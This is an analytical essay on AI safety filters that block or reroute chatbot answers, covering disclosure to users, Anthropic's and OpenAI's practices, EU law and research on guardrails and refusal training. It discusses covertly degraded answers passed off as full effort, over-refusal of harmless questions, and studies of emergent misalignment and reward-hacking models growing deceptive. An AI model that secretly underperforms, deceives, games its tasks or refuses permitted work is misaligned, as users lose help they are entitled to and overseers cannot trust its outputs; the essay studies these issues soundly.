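Anthropic's verification programmes can give applicants something more definite. The Cyber Verification Program is for people with a legitimate defensive purpose, and the Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had recently expanded both. Checking the applicant may separate useful biology from dangerous biology when the wording of a request cannot, which is a problem no notice can solve.

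These programmes don't help everyone whom the filters affect. A patient with one question about potassium, for example, wouldn't qualify for a programme meant for life sciences organisations. Anthropic's help pages list no equivalent programme for frontier AI development, the subject of the June dispute, so a researcher whom that filter mistakenly blocks can only send feedback, reword the request or accept the other model's answer.

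A useful notice for the pharmacy's patient would be short: "An automated filter stopped this answer, so it is incomplete. The filter covers biology and sometimes stops ordinary health questions. You can ask our pharmacist on this number." The patient would know why the answer stopped, without being accused of anything, and would have a person to ask in place of an appeal. An attacker would learn only what the interruption and Anthropic's public list of categories already reveal.

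If another model finished the answer, the notice should name it. Users can't decide whether the switch matters unless they know about it. A scientist checking a calculation might care which model produced it, though a patient may not care which model explained a blood test.

### OpenAI's rerouted conversations

OpenAI made disclosure depend on the user asking. In September 2025, after GPT-4o users complained that other models were answering them, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a system that rerouted sensitive or emotional messages to models it considered better suited to them. He said the routing worked message by message and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

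So OpenAI did intend ChatGPT to identify the model when asked. This is better than a rule against disclosing it, but it helps only people who already suspect a switch. Everyone sees Anthropic's label, including people who wouldn't think to ask.

Routing each message separately also makes it harder for users to find out which model answered them. Suppose a user writes about a bereavement and the system sends that message to a second model. The user finds the reply oddly formal and asks, "Which model are you?" Because that question is not emotional, the system may send it to the original model, which could correctly give its own name. The user would then wrongly conclude that no switch had taken place. Labeling each answer with the model that wrote it avoids this.

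A model also can't reliably identify itself, or the model that wrote an earlier reply, unless its context includes that information. The software that made the switch has this information, so it is better placed to tell the user.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it began rerouting requests that its systems flagged as a cybersecurity risk to the less capable GPT-5.2. It offered a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to people who needed the full model for legitimate security work. This rerouting resembles Anthropic's arrangement more than the emotional routing of 2025 does, because its purpose was to withhold an ability rather than to provide a more suitable reply. The case for telling the user at once is therefore stronger. A programmer who doesn't know about the switch may blame their own code for the poorer result.

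### What the developers' own rules say

Both companies publish rules against secretly weakened answers, but the rules apply to what the model does. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, say that an assistant should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, though it may keep its reasons to itself. It must not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that this is its best.

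Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 takes nearly the same position. Claude should be open about declining and should not pass off a weaker result as a full effort, which the constitution treats as a form of dishonesty. Claude doesn't always have to explain why, but it should tell users what it can't help with, even when an operator has instructed it otherwise, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

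Claude would have broken this rule if it had chosen to give a researcher poor advice on pretraining while appearing to help. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 was designed to produce much the same result by altering the prompt or the model's processing. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the system card, which a model secretly doing bad work would not do, but a sentence in a 319-page document doesn't tell a researcher which answers to distrust. The constitution's reason for openness is that people can then seek help elsewhere, and this applies whether the model or other software has limited the help.

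The rules have a similar gap when a filter stops an answer openly. The pharmacy may not instruct Claude to conceal that it won't discuss supplements. But if a classifier stops the answer, the pharmacy writes the message users see, and a rule about Claude's conduct doesn't prevent it from displaying "Connection error". Closing the gap would require a rule for operators, or software that always shows an accurate notice.

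Neither document requires a full explanation, and that seems right for filters too. A developer can tell users truthfully that a filter acted and what general subject it concerned, while keeping the threshold and the exact trigger private.

### Does the law require a reason?

No duty in the European Union's Digital Services Act or its AI Act clearly requires a company to explain a blocked chatbot answer.

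Article 17 of the Digital Services Act of 2022 is more promising. Under it, hosting services that restrict content because it is illegal or breaks their terms must give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the company relied on, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the outcome. If this applied to the question about potassium, the patient would be entitled to a much fuller explanation than chatbots now provide.

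Several parts of the article fit a chatbot poorly. It covers hosting providers, which store user-supplied information at the users' request. An assistant that saves conversations does some of this, but it mainly writes new text. The restriction must also concern information that the user provided, whereas an output filter withholds text that the company's own model wrote and usually leaves the patient's question on the screen.

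A lawyer for the patient could answer that the article also covers suspending a service "in whole or in part". If the company refuses to process a question because it thinks the question breaches its terms, it has arguably suspended part of the service because of something the user provided. This argument is weaker for blocked outputs than for blocked inputs. It is weaker still for blocks within a filter's safety margin, because it would be hard to say that a probably harmless request broke the terms.

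Article 17 applies more naturally when a company removes a chatbot that a user has published on its platform, takes down a shared conversation, or closes an account because of what someone wrote. A person could therefore have a right to know why their account was closed, but no clear right to know why the answers leading up to the closure were blocked.

Article 50 of the AI Act of 2024 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act's transparency duties do not cover telling users when a filter intervenes. A pharmacy can meet the Article 50 duty by labeling its system "AI assistant", without mentioning its filters.

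Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. High-risk systems include those used to prioritise emergency patients. If a hospital used an assistant that way, a patient might be able to demand an explanation of the decision. That explanation would cover the assistant's role in the decision, not every answer it failed to give. A general chatbot that stops mid-paragraph while discussing potassium makes no such decision, so the right doesn't apply.

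Article 53 requires companies that provide general-purpose models to give the businesses that build on them documentation of what the models can and cannot do. The pharmacy could therefore receive information about a model's limits, but the article does not require it to tell the patient.

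## Can the mismatch be removed without teaching the model the filter's rules?

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant, "Which household chemicals make a dangerous gas if you mix them?" Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* discusses almost the same question and tells Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending it. Most of them would be curious or worried about safety, so Claude can probably say which chemicals to keep apart and why. But Anthropic says that after the August update, Fable 5 still handed over to another model on some subjects, including toxicology. Whether the filter would catch this question is unknown, but suppose it does and no second model takes over.

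Training the model to refuse such questions would end the mismatch. The customer would get a refusal at once, and the model could explain it. But the customer would still have no answer, and training would also build the rule into the model, which external filters are partly meant to avoid.

Training would also make the two safeguards less independent. Suppose that, of all harmful requests, the filter misses 5 per cent and the model would help with 10 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail on only 0.5 per cent. If the model instead learned to refuse exactly what the filter blocks, it would help with everything the filter misses, and both would fail on 5 per cent.

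### Five designs and one question

| Design | What happens to the question about household chemicals | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Check the request before the model speaks | A canned message appears at once | The interrupted answer |
| Hold back the answer until the filter has checked it | The customer waits, then sees a full answer or a canned message | The interrupted answer, and sometimes the block |
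| Tell the model only that filters exist | The answer breaks off, and the model can say that a filter may have stopped it | Some false explanations |
| Put a factual record of each block in the context | The answer breaks off, and the model can say that a toxicology filter stopped it | Most false explanations, and part of the guesswork about the rule |
| Train the model on the policy | The model declines, or answers in part, in its own words | All three forms of mismatch, if the training matches the filter |

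The rate of mismatches is the product of two numbers:

P(mismatch) = P(filter blocks) × P(model willing, given a block)

Running the filter at a different point can improve or worsen the first number, because the filter judges different text. Training the model on the policy changes the second number. Telling the model about filters or recording their blocks is meant to improve what the model can say after a block, without changing either number.

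### Checking before the customer sees anything

If the software waits for the filter to check the question before replying, the customer never reads "Sure, I can explain that" and then sees the answer blocked. The delay is short because a question is usually much shorter than an answer. But the filter has to decide without any information about whether the model would write a safety warning or a recipe.

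Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, found that checking prompts with a filter can leave more harmless ones unanswered. Their filter, Jev, returns a probability in answer to a question written by the developer, such as whether a text is harmful. They tested it with a small Qwen model on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Without the filter, the model answered 73.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and failed to answer 1.2 per cent of the harmless ones. When Jev checked the prompts, only 2.4 per cent of the harmful ones were answered, but 10.8 per cent of the harmless ones went unanswered.

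*Safe responses matter* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, similarly attributes excessive refusals to guardrails that judge the input and ignore the output. It proposes using the model's internal activations to classify its output as the model runs, and reports fewer needless refusals without extra delay.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tested a mixed design. Jev blocked prompts that scored at least 0.9 and passed those below 0.3. For the rest, the model wrote an answer and Jev checked it before release. Only 8.1 per cent of the prompts needed this second check. The system failed to answer 4.0 per cent of the harmless prompts and answered 5.6 per cent of the harmful ones.

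The drop from 10.8 to 4.0 per cent came from the more lenient check on the prompt, not from reading the answer. When the researchers recalculated the results without the answer check, 1.6 per cent of the harmless prompts went unanswered, and the system answered 6.5 per cent of the harmful ones. Adding the answer check stopped seven more responses to harmful prompts and six more to harmless ones. A single prompt check with a better threshold did nearly as well as the mixed design, whose remaining advantage did not appear consistently on separate test data.

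Reading the answer can still let through some questions that the simple prompt check would block. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, high enough to be blocked, but the model's answer scored 0.03. The answer to the question about household chemicals could also score low if it consisted of warnings. But it could score high, as happened with a question about choking an opponent in judo, which scored 0.88 and whose answer scored 0.80.

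These results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and answers of at most 120 tokens. Jev saw each answer without the question. A larger model might write safer or more dangerous answers. The researchers counted the extra checks but did not measure the delay, which would be the whole time the model takes to write a long answer.

### Telling the model about the filter

Anthropic's constitution already tells Claude that it is "not the only safeguard against misuse" and that it can rely on Anthropic and operators to have independent safeguards. The constitution does not list the filters' rules.

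This reveals almost nothing to an attacker, and it gives the model a possible explanation when an answer breaks off. But it could also increase the number of mismatches. Anthropic includes the statement so that Claude will not behave as "the last line of defense" in grey areas. A model that acts on this will answer more borderline questions, and the filter will block some of those answers. The customer asking about household chemicals is still better off with such a model, because a more cautious one might refuse even when the filter would have let the answer through.

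Adding a record of each block to the context, such as "An automated filter stopped this answer. Category: toxicology", would be more useful. But anyone could then ask the model for the category, and the added text may change how the model answers later questions.

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which the researchers trained a guard model to label a request and write a short reason. If the guard finds a concern, the software puts the reason in front of the request before the language model answers. The researchers call this "soft gating", in contrast to a filter that replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

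On prompts with typing errors and other noise, judges preferred GPT-4o-mini's answers with the guard's advice in 63 per cent of comparisons and its answers without the advice in 34 per cent. On questions that tested honesty about the model's limits, such as a request for live weather, the figures were 69 and 28 per cent. But when GPT-4o wrote the advice, the answers to noisy prompts got worse more often than they got better. A badly written or irrelevant note in the context can therefore make answers worse.

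The test provides less evidence about blocked requests, because both comparisons used harmless prompts. The claim that advice reduces needless refusals rests mainly on two worked examples. The extra delay was 2 to 10 per cent, depending on how many requests were harmful.

Soft gating also gives up a filter's ability to block a manipulated model's answer. If the guard warns that the question about household chemicals could help someone make a toxic gas, the model can weigh the warning and answer safely, but a manipulated model can ignore it. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a stricter version for AI agents, in which the guard's feedback enters the context with an instruction to revise the plan or refuse. In both systems, the added text is meant to guide the model's behavior, whereas a record of a block would only describe what other software had done.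 No published experiment seems to have given a model such a record and then measured its explanations and later answers.

### Training the model on the policy

OpenAI has trained models to give as much of an answer as its policy allows. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how. First, a model writes example answers with the policy in its context. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains on the examples, so the new model learns to apply the rules without being shown them. In a second stage, the model tries out answers and receives a reward for each:

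r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the policy, both from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a detailed recipe for a toxic gas might have h = 0.9 and s = 0, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1. An answer that names the products to keep apart and says what to do after an accident, but gives no quantities, might have h = 0.7 and s = 1, so it earns 0.7. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and well-explained refusals, so the model can still earn a reward when it has to decline.

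Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two models that were otherwise built alike, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The new method made answers safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it was as safe as refusal training and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged that 90 per cent of its answers to questions about illicit behaviour were safe, compared with 87 per cent for refusal training. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30 per cent.

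In the study, OpenAI compared two ways of teaching a policy to its own models. It did not include a model that had never learned the policy, or count how often an external filter would have blocked the answers. The study therefore shows that a model can learn rules without refusing bluntly, but it does not show that training makes a model's decisions match a filter's.

A model can follow the policy perfectly and still disagree with the filter. In the earlier invented example, the filter blocks 50 requests, of which the policy allows 30 and forbids 20. Before training, the model would have answered 34 of them. After perfect training on the policy, it would answer only the 30 allowed requests, so mismatches would fall only from 34 to 30. To remove the remaining 30, the developer would have to teach the model to refuse harmless requests that the filter blocks by mistake.

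Anthropic's safety margin makes this problem worse, because a model that had learned the filter's behaviour would refuse everything inside the margin too. The model could also become outdated. After the August update, a model trained on the June rules would have kept refusing questions that the new classifier allowed.

### What refusal training does to harmless questions

The effect of a trained rule on harmless questions depends heavily on how developers teach it. In *Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026), Kim and Kim trained four base models, which had no earlier training as assistants. Each learned from 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 examples of how to respond to a harmful request. Kim and Kim split these safety responses into a stock refusal sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that followed, then trained versions of each model on different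 parts.

The table shows how often two of the models answered harmless questions that sound harmful (from XSTest) and harmful questions (from MaliciousInstruct).

| Content of the safety examples | Llama, harmless | Llama, harmful | Mistral, harmless | Mistral, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
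| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Removing the stock sentence nearly doubled the share of harmless questions that Llama answered. For example, the version trained with the sentence refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the version trained on reasons alone gave instructions. But the models also answered a few more of the harmful questions. On jailbreak tests, the versions trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on both the reasons and the sentence.

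Repetition seems to be part of the cause. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every reason, Llama answered only 44 per cent of the harmless questions, although the phrase is not a refusal. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones raised the share from 39 to 55 per cent. The researchers also removed words from the prompts to see which most affected the model's first word. The version trained with stock refusals often depended on alarming or irrelevant words, while the other depended mainly on words that carried the meaning.

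A developer who trained a model to answer toxicology questions with one canned sentence might therefore teach it to refuse questions containing words like "chemical" and "gas". The customer asking about mixing cleaners would get a refusal, and so might someone asking how to clean a gas cooker. Teaching the model why a particular recipe is dangerous would probably cause fewer needless refusals.

The study does not show how much caution a rule adds compared with having no rule, because every version in the main comparison had some safety training. The data sets were also tiny by commercial standards, though the same pattern appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

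Kim and Kim found a similar effect without any training. They gave base models five example exchanges in the context, two of them about harmful requests. Llama answered 81 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions when those two examples contained only reasons, and 52 per cent when they also contained a refusal sentence. This is another argument against storing a canned refusal as the model's own reply. If commercial assistants react the same way, one blocked answer about household chemicals could make the model more likely to refuse the customer's next harmless question. A plain record that a filter acted might avoid this, but Kim and Kim did not test one.

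### Does a narrow rule stay narrow?

Kim and Kim tested how far a refusal habit spreads by adding the stock sentence only to training examples that contained one chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). They compared each resulting model with the one trained on reasons alone, using 50 harmless questions for each word.

The effect was strongest for the word the researchers had chosen. The share of harmless questions containing "shoot" that Llama answered fell from 88 to 72 per cent when "shoot" was the chosen word, and the share for "money" fell from 60 to 36 per cent when "money" was chosen. The shares for the other words mostly stayed within six points of their original levels. The researchers present the effect as tied to the chosen word, but the share for "money" also fell to 42 per cent in all four versions where a different word was chosen. The study does not explain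 this drop.

Llama's general ability hardly changed. Its average score across six tests of knowledge and reasoning was between 53 and 54 per cent whichever parts of the safety responses the researchers used.

Other research has found training effects that spread much further. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to behave badly in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found this effect after training on bad advice in several fields, but not after training on good advice in the same fields. After training on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they became more deceptive.

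*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the spread is uneven and that a model's internal activations before the narrow training partly predict where it will appear. Researchers still disagree about why the spread happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the measured size of the spread can change substantially with the judge or the threshold.

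These studies show that narrow training can change a model broadly, but they are weak evidence that training on a filter's rules would, because a rule against discussing toxicology is very different from insecure code or bad advice. The result for good advice suggests that training on sensible rules might not cause this harm.

Anthropic is more worried about rules that make a model unhelpful. The constitution says that training even narrow behaviour "often has broad effects" on the model's understanding of who it is. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might conclude from such a rule that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. A rule to refuse harmless toxicology questions could have the same effect. The constitution presents this as Anthropic's current understanding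 and reports no experiment that tests it.

Broad effects can also be good. Anthropic reports on its alignment research blog that after it trained Claude on a small set of chats about users' ethical dilemmas, in which Claude gave advice, harmful behaviour fell to zero in a very different test. In that test, Claude used tools on its own and faced a dilemma itself. It is therefore important to know what else a model learns from a filter's rule, but nobody seems to have measured this for toxicology rules.

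### Knowing a rule and adopting it

A model could in principle know a filter's rule without adopting it, just as a pharmacist can know that the shop's website blocks questions about toxic gases and still think they are worth answering. A model *knows* the rule if it can correctly say what the filter tends to block, and has *adopted* it if it treats the rule as its own reason to refuse, and so declines the question about household chemicals even where no filter applies. A model that only knew the rule could warn the customer that the answer might be cut off, and then give it.

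Existing experiments do not separate removing the mismatch from teaching the model the filter's rules. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) comes close by asking models to state their safety policies and then checking what they do. But those are the models' own rules, and the study counts blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, such as when Azure's filter stopped a prompt before OpenAI's o4-mini could answer it. For those prompts, the results can't distinguish a model that would have answered from one that had adopted the filter's rule.

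Yuan and colleagues trained their models to act on a policy and intended the models to adopt it. They did not report whether the models would answer differently if told that the policy no longer applied. Kim and Kim measured which questions their models answered but did not ask the models to describe the rule they had learned.

Anthropic's work gives some reason to think that knowledge a model gains in training may also change its behaviour. Anthropic also trained Claude on documents about its constitution, which resembled ordinary reading material and did not demonstrate the desired behaviour, and found that this too reduced harmful behaviour. But those documents describe values that Anthropic wants Claude to hold, and a document describing a separate filter as broad and often mistaken might have a different effect.

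How developers explain a rule could affect how broadly the model applies it. Anthropic says that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. That is useful for a principle the model should adopt. With a filter's rule, developers would also have to explain why only the filter should apply it, or the model might extend it to every question about chemicals.

Until someone tests this, it is safer to put information about a filter in the model's context than to train the model on it. If a record of a block makes the model too cautious, the effect should end with the conversation, whereas a trained rule would affect every conversation.
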